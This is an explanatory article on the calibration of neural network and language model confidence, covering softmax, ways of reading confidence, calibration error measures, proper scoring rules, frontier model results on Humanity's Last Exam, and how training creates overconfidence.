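# Calibration of neural network outputs, and whether extra computation improves it

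## How neural networks express probabilities, and what calibration means

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Many networks return a probability along with their answer. An image classifier that labels a scan "benign" may give that label a probability of 0.87, and a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, assigns a probability to every word it could write next. Calibration is the match between such probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. For a network that answers questions, confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer, and the network is calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the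 time.

Calibration is a decades-old idea in statistics and meteorology, but developers of language models seldom publish figures on it. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks but no measure of calibration in any report. They offer the review as an illustration, not a full survey.

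### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each possible answer. These scores, the logits, can be any real numbers, including negative ones. The softmax function turns K logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

For example, three possible answers might have logits 4, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63. Dividing each exponential by 63 gives about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. For any logits, the results lie between 0 and 1 and, apart from rounding, sum to 1.

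Softmax guarantees that its outputs sum to one, but not that they match how often the network is right. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 0 changes the outputs to 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003. The order of the answers stays the same, but the implied error rate falls from roughly one in eight to one in 55. At most one of these rates can match how often the network is actually wrong in such cases, and either will match only if training has put the logits on the right scale.

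A language model applies the same function to a vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token comes next given the text so far, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

Sampling temperature changes the draw. It is a number T that divides all the logits before the softmax step. At T = 0.5 the logits 4, 2, 0 become 8, 4, 0, so the leading token gets 0.98; at T = 2 they become 2, 1, 0 and the probabilities flatten to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. People usually choose T for the quality of the text: as Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, note, peaked distributions make for repetitive text and flat ones for incoherent text. It follows that a sampling frequency means little until one knows the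 temperature behind it. (Choosing T on labelled cases in order to repair calibration is a separate use of the same division, temperature scaling, which comes up under methods of improvement.)

### Three ways to read a language model's confidence

An image classifier's confidence is, by convention, the softmax probability of its top class. A language model writes text, and researchers extract a confidence from it in at least three ways.

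One measure of a network's confidence is the *answer-token probability*, the probability it gives to the token or tokens of its answer. In multiple choice, the prompt stops where the option's letter should come, and researchers read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, add together the probabilities of the different spellings of an option ("A", "A.", "a" and so on) and rescale so that the options sum to one. Free-text answers are harder to handle because the product of the token probabilities shrinks with every token. A common remedy is to use the geometric mean instead. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6.

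An answer's token probability is defined only relative to a particular prompt, and the choice of prompt matters a great deal. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took the answers of five open models on four question sets, kept each answer fixed, and changed only the text before it. The mean score of the answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The preceding text also affected how these scores compared with stated confidence, and most of that effect came from the wording of the instruction.

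*Answer agreement* estimates confidence without access to the network's internals. It involves asking the same question many times at a temperature above zero, grouping the replies by meaning, and calculating the share that falls in the same group as the answer. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) also uses two variants, the proportion of answer pairs that match when the problem is reworded and the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the replies are spread more evenly over different meanings.

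Finally, a model can express probability as *stated confidence*, by writing a number between 0 and 1 or a phrase such as "almost certain" when the prompt asks for one. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated confidence merely repeats the token probabilities. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from their employer, Google DeepMind. Six measures built from token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the network's internal activity at the line break just after the answer explained 38%. When they transplanted that activity from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence dropped, even though the question and answer were unchanged. Stated confidence is therefore a partly separate signal from the token probabilities, but these results don't establish whether it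 is a better one.

The three readings of confidence can differ widely for the same correct answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache. Of twenty sampled replies, eighteen are correct: six name acetaminophen and twelve name ibuprofen. Agreement on acetaminophen is therefore 6 out of 20, or 0.3, even though the answer is correct. To illustrate the other two readings, suppose that the model is sampled at T = 1 and splits its acetaminophen replies evenly between the generic name and the brand name Tylenol. Each wording then has a probability of about 0.15. Suppose also that the model states a confidence of 0.95 when prompted for a number.

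The figures in this example are partly invented, but the gaps are realistic. On questions with exactly one right answer, Wang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 48% for Llama 3.1 70B. Its average stated confidence was 95%, its confidence from token probabilities 78%, and its answer agreement 51%. Agreement looks excellent there. On questions with six acceptable answers accuracy rose to 62% and agreement fell to 36%, for the reason that the headache question makes plain, while stated confidence barely moved. Nor is stated confidence always the highest of the three. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) shows a model that picks the right caption for a picture with a token confidence of 90% and a stated confidence of 59%. (The token figures for the four captions add up to 300%, so they cannot be a single distribution over the options.)

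Any claim that a language model is or isn't calibrated has to say which of these readings it is about.

### The definition, and a predictor that satisfies it too easily

Let X be a case, for instance a question. Let f(X) be the confidence that the model reports on it, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is calibrated if, for every value p that it reports,

Pr(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

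This means that among the cases with confidence p, a share p turn out right. The probability on the left is an average over all the cases that receive p, which may have little else in common, so calibration depends on the distribution of cases as well as on the model. Suppose a model reports 0.8 on history and chemistry questions, and gets 90% of the history questions and 70% of the chemistry questions right. On an even mixture, it is perfectly calibrated. On a test with four chemistry questions for each history question, its accuracy at 0.8 drops to 74%, and the same model is overconfident.

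*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six methods, four of them based on neural networks, on artificial data with known true probabilities. All six were well calibrated on data like the training data, but none of the four neural methods reliably showed more uncertainty on points far away from it.

Calibration is also distinct from accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Changing the confidences a model reports, but not its answers, leaves its accuracy the same. A model can even be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between cases. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 0.7. It meets the definition exactly, because 0.7 is the only value of p that occurs and 70% of the cases with that value are right. A user can learn the model's overall accuracy from the reported confidence, but not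 which answers are more likely to be right.

The constant predictor lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and the constant predictor gets 0.5, the same as random ranking. In the Gemma experiment, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 and the length-normalised token score had 0.75. Calibration can also fail when discrimination is good. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence of a calibrated model ruins its calibration without changing its AUROC.

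### Proper scoring rules

A measure of calibration alone, such as the expected calibration error (ECE) in the next section, gives the constant predictor a perfect result. Forecasters therefore also use scores that penalise each forecast individually. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability p and the outcome y, (p − y)², averaged over cases. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), a weather study, notes that its logarithmic score is the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers minimise in training.

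Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, he was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the expected penalty is lowest when, and only when, the forecaster reports the probability she believes. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If she believes q and reports p, she expects a penalty of

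q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q. If she believes the probability is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.24, while reporting 1 raises it to 0.40.

Log loss is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. A forecast of 0.001 for an event that then happens receives a penalty of 6.9, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, shows that log loss is no longer proper if its penalty is capped by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.0005 then does better to report zero, because her penalty is the same if the event happens and slightly lower if it doesn't.

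Proper scores depend on both calibration and discrimination. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* describes a hypothetical image classifier that is right on half of its images, and gives several alternative estimates of its own correctness. The AUROC and Brier values below are calculated from the essay's figures. The last column shows the accuracy on the half of the images with higher confidence, after discarding the rest.

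| Confidence on the two halves | Accuracy on the two halves | Calibrated | AUROC | Brier score | Accuracy after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% and 50% | yes | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% and 40% | yes | 0.60 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% and 20% | yes | 0.80 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 80% and 20% | no | 0.80 | 0.29 | 80% |

The overconfident estimate in the last row ranks the images as well as the one above it, but its Brier score is worse than the constant's. A poor Brier score alone does not show whether the probabilities or the ranking are at fault. The choice of score also matters. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper scoring rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data.

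### What calibrated probabilities are useful for

Calibrated probabilities are useful in practice mainly because one can act on them without first collecting the outcomes. Suppose a bank earns 10 on each repaid loan and loses 90 on each default. Its expected profit at a default probability p is 10 − 100p, so it should refuse every applicant with p above 0.1. This threshold depends only on the bank's gain and loss, and it is correct as long as p is calibrated on the bank's applicants. If customers with a reported probability of 0.1 default 20% of the time, the bank loses an average of 10 on each of them and cannot tell this from the scores.

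Calibration also matters when a network can abstain. A hospital may want a network to pass doubtful scans to a doctor, or an automated agent may have to decide between acting and asking its user. If the confidences are calibrated, the operator can predict the accuracy of the remaining answers by averaging their confidences. In the last row of the table, the confidences average 0.8, so an operator who wants 80% accuracy would keep every image, but only 50% of the answers would be correct.

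Calibration also matters when we combine a probability with other evidence. A confidence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose an independent check gives a result that is three times as likely if the answer is right as if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds triple to 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92. But if only 60% of the answers marked 0.8 are right, the correct odds after the check are 4.5 to 1, a probability of 0.82, and every later step that relies on the 0.92 will also be wrong.

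Calibration concerns only the average over all patients who received the same score, so it guarantees nothing about a single patient. A doctor would like the probability of disease given everything about that patient, Pr(Y = 1 | X = x), but ordinarily nobody can check this directly because each patient has only one outcome. How good the individual decisions are depends on discrimination. Where labelled outcomes are available, a badly calibrated score that ranks cases well is enough for setting a threshold. In the ICLR Blogposts essay's example, the operator of an overconfident classifier can check on past images that a cut-off of 0.8 yields 80% accuracy, without assuming that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being correct.

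## How calibration error is measured

The definition of calibration sets a condition for every confidence level p, but a test contains only a limited number of answers. Many networks give nearly every answer a slightly different confidence, so most levels occur only once, and a single outcome, either 0 or 1, is not enough to estimate accuracy at that level. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidences into bins and compare the average confidence with the average outcome in each bin.

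### Reliability diagrams and binned errors

A reliability diagram plots these averages. Confidence runs along the horizontal axis, and each bin has a bar whose height is the share of its answers that were right. If the model is calibrated, the bars reach the diagonal, apart from random variation. Shorter bars mean overconfidence and taller ones underconfidence. The bins can have equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) or hold equal numbers of answers. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, note that there is no consensus on how many bins to use, and that 10, 15 and 20 are the usual choices.

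The bars in a reliability diagram are easy to misread because they don't show the average confidence in each bin, which may not be at the bin's centre. The calibration gap is the difference between that average and the bar's height. Kängsepp and colleagues give the example of a bin from 0 to 0.1 with a bar of height 0.08. If the average confidence is 0.02, the model is underconfident by 0.06 in that bin. If the average is 0.08, the model is perfectly calibrated there, but the bar looks the same. They suggest slanting the top of each bar at 45 degrees, so that its vertical distance from the diagonal equals the gap.

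Two common measures turn the diagram into a single number. Suppose a test has N answers, and bin k holds nₖ of them, with average confidence confₖ and accuracy accₖ. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |accₖ − confₖ|

The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

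RMS error = √( Σₖ (nₖ/N) · (accₖ − confₖ)² )

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 40 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 30 of them are right. The first group has an accuracy of 0.8, so its gap is 0.1, and the second group has no gap. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the RMS error is √(0.5 × 0.01), or about 0.071.

Squaring puts more weight on large gaps, so the RMS error is never below the ECE. The ECE is never below the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy (here 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05), because gaps in opposite directions cancel in that difference but not in the ECE.

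Tests of language models often use the RMS error with bins of equal size. *AssertBench* (2025) sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into bins of 50, which would reproduce the two groups in the example. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of machine-written proofs in theoretical computer science, applies the same measure to 398 problems with a bin setting of 40. Each model outputs its confidence while writing the proof, before an external checker accepts or rejects it.

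### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score of the hundred answers is 0.205. The 40 right answers at 0.9 each incur a penalty of 0.01 and the 10 wrong ones 0.81; at 0.6 the penalties are 0.16 for each of the 30 right answers and 0.36 for each of the 20 wrong ones. These add up to 20.5. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split such a score into three parts. If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, and acc is the overall accuracy, then

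Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(confₖ − accₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(accₖ − acc)² + acc(1 − acc)

The first sum is called reliability, although a low value is good. It is the square of the RMS calibration error and equals 0.005 in the example. The second sum, resolution, measures how far the bin accuracies spread around the overall accuracy. In the example, the bin accuracies are 0.8 and 0.6 and the overall accuracy is 0.7, so resolution is 0.01. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on how often the model is right and equals 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Together they give 0.005 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.205.

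The decomposition shows how much a correction would improve the Brier score. If the model reported 0.8 instead of 0.9 on the first group, reliability would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.200. If it reported 0.7 on every question, reliability would also be zero, but so would resolution, and the Brier score would be 0.210, which is worse than the miscalibrated model's.

### What goes wrong with ECE

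The value of the ECE depends on the bins. Suppose that 35 of the 50 answers at 0.6 had been right, instead of 30. The model is then underconfident by 0.1 in that group and overconfident by 0.1 in the other, so its ECE is 0.1. With a single bin for all hundred answers, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75 and the ECE is zero. Merging bins can lower the ECE in this way but can never raise it. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models appeared better calibrated.

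Very narrow bins inflate the measured error because each contains few answers. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidence is always close to 0.5 and each bin holds ten of its answers, it will often get three, four, six or seven right instead of five. On average, its accuracy in a bin will differ from 0.5 by 0.12. This difference adds to the ECE even though the model is perfectly calibrated. With 100 answers per bin, the average difference is still 0.04.

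A simple correction subtracts an estimate of the part due to chance, accₖ(1 − accₖ)/(nₖ − 1), from each bin's squared gap. In the original example of the hundred answers, it lowers the RMS error from 0.071 to 0.030. Over half of the apparent error could therefore be noise, and a hundred answers are too few to judge a model's calibration reliably.

Kängsepp and colleagues prove that computing a binned ECE amounts to fitting a curve from confidence to accuracy on the test data, with a slope of 1 inside each bin, and measuring its average distance from the diagonal. They therefore propose choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, which means fitting the curve with different numbers of bins on one part of the test data and keeping the number whose curve best predicts the outcomes in the rest. A smoother curve can also be fitted, and in their experiments several smooth families were typically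 closer to the true curve than the binned curve was. Fitting a smoother curve requires an assumption about its shape, and the estimated error will be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

The ECE's other defect is that it is discontinuous, which more data and better bins don't fix. For example, if half the statements in a set are true and a predictor gives every statement a probability of 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is 0. If it instead gives 0.49 to each true statement and 0.51 to each false one, the probability in each group differs by 0.51 from the fraction of statements that are true (1 and 0 respectively), so the ECE jumps to 0.51. However small the changes to the probabilities are, the ECE still jumps to about 0.5.

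Błasiok and colleagues reverse this example so that the true statements receive the slightly higher probability. That predictor separates true from false perfectly, but its ECE still jumps to almost 0.5. They expect ordinary neural networks to have a similar problem. A network with a different output for almost every input resembles the nudged predictor, and its exact ECE is likely to greatly overstate how far it is from calibrated.

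### Distance from calibration

Their remedy starts from a different question, namely how much one would have to change the predictions to make them calibrated. The *distance from calibration* of a predictor f is the smallest average change that turns it into a perfectly calibrated predictor g:

distance(f) = min over calibrated g of the average of |f(X) − g(X)|

The nudged predictor needs a change of only 0.01 per statement to return to 0.5, so its distance is 0.01.

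The *smooth calibration error* is a related measure that one can compute from a list of confidences and outcomes. It is the largest value that the average of

w(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))

can reach, where w is a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the confidence. If w could be any such function, the best choice would be +1 wherever the model is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident, and the result would be the ECE. The smooth error adds one restriction: w may not change faster than the confidence does. Between 0.49 and 0.51 it can change by at most 0.02, so the two large gaps in the nudged example, which have opposite signs, almost cancel. The table compares the measures, with values calculated for this example.

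| Measure | 0.5 on every statement | 0.49 if true, 0.51 if false |
|---|---|---|
| ECE without bins | 0 | 0.51 |
| ECE with 10 equal-width bins | 0 | 0.51 |
| ECE with 15 equal-width bins | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from calibration | 0 | 0.01 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0 | 0.005 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The ECE with ten bins is completely different from the ECE with fifteen, because only the ten-bin version has a boundary at 0.5. For the hundred answers, whose confidences are far apart, the ECE, the distance from calibration and the smooth calibration error are all 0.05.

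The distance itself usually cannot be determined from the record of confidences and outcomes. Two sets of questions can produce identical records while the nearest calibrated predictor is much closer for one set than for the other, because a calibrated predictor may assign different confidences to questions that f gave the same confidence. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the smooth error lies between half and twice the smallest distance compatible with the record. They also show that the true distance can be as large as roughly the square root of that minimum, and that no measure based on the record alone can narrow this range in general. If the minimum is 0.01, the true distance might be 0.01 or about 0.1. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) reports that, for the largest distance compatible with the record, telling a value around ε from one around ε²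 can take a number of samples that grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs.

Błasiok and colleagues recommend that researchers who use bins shift the boundaries at random and add the bin width to the ECE. Apart from sampling error, the sum is always an upper bound on the distance, whereas the binned ECE alone can be smaller than the distance. With ten bins, the bound for the hundred answers is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15.

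Another option is SmoothECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran developed later. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), it averages the differences between outcome and confidence over neighbouring confidences, using bell-shaped weights. A search sets the width of the bell equal to the resulting error, so the user doesn't have to choose it. The same kind of smoothing gives a reliability diagram with a curve in place of bars, and in *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) the curve mostly agreed with the binned version. However, *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that these plots leave out sharpness, a relative of Murphy's resolution, and found them hard to use for choosing between two recalibration methods.

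### Why calibration alone is a bad thing to reward

Even with these improvements, calibration is not a safe thing to reward. In 1985 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that a calibration score applied to a finite set of forecasts is improper, meaning that a forecaster can improve her score by reporting probabilities she does not believe.

Suppose Ann and Bob compete for one seat, and a forecaster must announce each candidate's probability of winning. She believes the probabilities are 0.8 for Ann and 0.2 for Bob. If she announces these and Ann wins, both forecasts are off by 0.2, so her ECE is 0.2. If Bob wins, her ECE is 0.8. Her expected ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. But if she announces 0.5 for both, her ECE, smooth calibration error and distance from calibration are all certain to be zero, because exactly one candidate will win. The Brier score instead gives her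 an incentive to be honest, since her expected penalty is 0.16 if she announces her beliefs and 0.25 if she announces 0.5 for both.

Seidenfeld argued that the score gives a forecaster an incentive to ignore what she knows about the particular case, because she can score better by using the frequency in a larger class, which is easier to predict. Here the larger class is candidates in two-way races, exactly half of whom win.

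He made two further objections to calibration as a test of forecasters. First, if a forecaster's probabilities obey the axioms of probability and she learns each outcome before making the next forecast, she is already practically certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. A rival with quite different opinions is practically certain of the same about his own forecasts, so the prospect of long-run calibration gives neither a reason to prefer their own. Second, a calibration curve means little unless one knows how the questions are connected. If a hundred answers all depend on one fact, they will be right or wrong together, and the curve contains about as much information as a single answer.

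The argument is stronger against using calibration as a reward than against using it to diagnose a fault. An outsider with a record of outcomes can still find that events a forecaster gave a 90% probability happen 60% of the time, whatever the forecaster expected beforehand. Murphy's decomposition allows for both uses, because reliability is one component of a proper score and a forecaster who hedges scores worse on resolution.

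### How frontier models score

Developers seldom report calibration figures. The best-known outside figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in January 2025. Each model must give an explanation, a short exact answer and "your confidence score between 0% and 100% for your answer". Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard, calculates an RMS calibration error from these stated confidence scores. The figures therefore don't measure the calibration of answer-token probabilities or answer agreement.

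*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the exam, reported calibration errors above 70% for every model tested. The next table gives Scale AI's results of 1 May 2026, taken from the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column is a baseline, calculated as the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

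| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always 100% confident (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44 | 38 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark | 41 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46 | 51 | 54 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8 | 79 | 92 |
| Nova Pro | 4 | 80 | 96 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the highest accuracy in the table, but its calibration error is almost what it would be if the model gave 100% confidence for every answer. GPT-5.4 Pro does clearly better than that. An earlier copy of *Humanity's Last Exam*, with results from 18 February, lists errors of 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over the spring, OpenAI's later model improved on GPT-5 Pro by 11 points, while Anthropic's later model did not improve on Claude Opus 4.6.

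Part of the fall in calibration error since 2025 comes from higher accuracy, because an overconfident model looks better calibrated when it is right more often. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had an error of 83% at an accuracy of 8%. If it had always stated 100% confidence, its error would have been 92%. Proportionally, o1's error was slightly further below this baseline than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's is below its own.

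A low error can also come from confidences that carry no information. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined why o3 had an error of only 34% when o4-mini had 57%. When they replaced each model's stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100, the error for o3 barely changed, at 36%. The accuracy of o3 also did not clearly rise with its stated confidence. The model had spread its confidences almost evenly from 0 to 100, which lowers the error on an exam where most answers are wrong. By the same logic, GPT-5.4 Pro could bring its error from 38% to below 10% by stating 50% on every question.

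The wording of the prompt also affects the measured error. o3 solved almost all the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but its calibration error was 24% because it was underconfident. When Han and colleagues also asked it to explain its confidence score, it still gave no explanation, but its low confidence scores disappeared and the error fell to 9%.

Differences of a point or two in calibration error on the exam are probably not meaningful. The published errors for o1, o3-mini and o4-mini are slightly smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, although an RMS calibration error cannot be smaller than that gap. For o1, the gap is 85 points and the published error is 83.

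The organisers also raised the errors by testing each question on leading models and rejecting those the models could answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. The model is calibrated, but if the organisers keep only the 20 questions it got wrong, it appears overconfident, with 80% confidence and no correct answers. Newer models were not used in this filtering, so the effect on them should be weaker, but questions that misled earlier models may well mislead them too.

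Some of the answer keys are wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers and tested the models again. On the full exam, the calibration error of GPT-5.2 fell from 45% to 36% and that of Grok-4.1 from 73% to 63%, so faulty items accounted for about ten points of the measured error, and a large error remained. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63% to 28%.

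Calibration error also does not measure how often a model makes things up, although Phan and colleagues treat it as a sign of that. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the counterexample of a model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence, which has a calibration error of zero.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) ranks fifteen models by Brier score and gives a different result. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was again the most accurate, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the better Brier score, 0.103. A human tester was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105. Always stating 70.5% confidence would have given the tester 0.208, so the 0.105 reflects an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as well as calibration. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. The largest source of miscalibration was a group of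 unknowable questions, on which the models stated 25% confidence but were right far more often.

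## How training creates and destroys calibration

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss on examples. For most classifiers and language models, this is log loss, a proper scoring rule. Expected log loss is lowest when a predictor gives every case its true probability, and such a predictor is calibrated. Real networks never reach this minimum because their weights, training examples and training time are limited. Many are still well calibrated, but others are badly overconfident.

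### Local loss optimality

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it reports 70%. Replacing 0.7 with 0.6 wherever it occurs would lower the loss, even though the model would have learned nothing new about any case. The average log loss on those answers would fall from 0.696 to 0.673, and the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24. If training keeps lowering the loss, it should eventually make such a simple change and close the gap.

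Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Let κ be any rule that takes a reported probability and returns another one, and let ℓ be any strictly proper loss. Then a predictor f is perfectly calibrated if and only if, for every κ,

E[ℓ(Y, f(X))] ≤ E[ℓ(Y, κ(f(X)))]

If f is calibrated, a fraction v of the cases where it outputs v turn out true. A strictly proper loss on those cases is lowest at v, so no remapping κ can lower it. If f is not calibrated, replacing each v with the fraction of its cases that turn out true lowers the loss.

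This condition is called local loss optimality because it compares f only with versions of itself whose outputs have been remapped. A model can satisfy it and still be far from the best predictor. For example, a predictor that always reports its overall accuracy satisfies it.

A real network cannot apply every conceivable κ, some of which jump wildly between neighbouring values. The theorem therefore has a version for gradual corrections. For the Brier score, adding a correction η(f(X)) to the report lowers the expected penalty by

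E[2(Y − f(X)) · η(f(X)) − η(f(X))²]

The post-processing gap is the largest reduction that any η can achieve if it changes no faster than the confidence does. The smooth calibration error has the same restriction, and the two are closely tied:

(smooth error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth error)

Dropping the squared term gives the upper bound, and setting η to the best weight function times the smooth error gives the lower bound. If a model always reports 0.7 and is right 60% of the time, the smooth error is 0.1 and the gap is 0.01, which equals the lower bound. Training can therefore leave only 0.01 of Brier score to gain while the model's reports are still off by ten percentage points.

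Błasiok and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that training reaches the condition when the correction is easy for the network to learn. They reason that a few additional layers could carry out a gradual correction, so if a network still needed one, further training could easily have reduced the loss. They prove calibration only for an idealised procedure that minimises the loss plus a penalty on complexity. The procedure must search a family of functions that includes the corrected versions of its members, and adding a correction may increase the penalty only slightly. Ordinary training may behave like this procedure, but that remains an open hypothesis.

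Logistic regression shows what happens when a model cannot express the correction. It minimises log loss, and its logit is a linear function of the input. In the paper's example, two classes are equally common, and the single input x is spread evenly from −3 to 1 in class 0 and from −1 to 3 in class 1. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0.5 between −1 and 1, 0 to the left of that range and 1 to the right. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve to these values. The curve with the lowest log loss, calculated for this example, reaches about 0.81 at x = 1. Just below that point, the predicted probability is about 0.8 for cases that belong to class 1 only half the time. Logistic regression can also produce a flat line at 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss.

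### Two generations of image classifiers

Newer, more accurate image classifiers once seemed to be worse calibrated than older ones. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Most of the other networks they tested, on pictures and on documents, had an ECE of 4% to 10%.

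Guo and colleagues then varied one feature at a time. ECE grew as they added layers to a ResNet and as they widened a 14-layer ResNet. Batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network in a stable range during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. They said that they could not claim causality for any of these factors. Weight decay has since gained some theoretical support. It is the usual form of an L₂ penalty, and *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) derives its bounds on calibration error from a version of the post-processing gap in which the correction is applied to the logits.

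A network trained to minimise a proper loss can still become very overconfident. Large networks can classify almost every training image correctly. From then on, the easiest way to lower the training loss is to raise the confidence, because higher confidence always lowers the loss when every prediction is correct. As a simplified example with two classes, suppose a network classifies every training image correctly and gives every image the same confidence. Raising that confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the log loss on the training images from 0.105 to 0.010. Suppose accuracy on new images rises from 71% to 73% over the same period. The log loss on these images still increases from 0.74 to 1.25, because the loss on each mistake doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. With a confidence of 0.73, matching the accuracy, it would have been 0.58.

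Guo and colleagues observed this pattern in a 110-layer ResNet. Log loss and error on the test images both dropped when training switched to smaller steps. Log loss then rose for the rest of training, while error fell from 29% to 27%. The network's probabilities had overfitted but its answers had not, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have had good reason to keep training.

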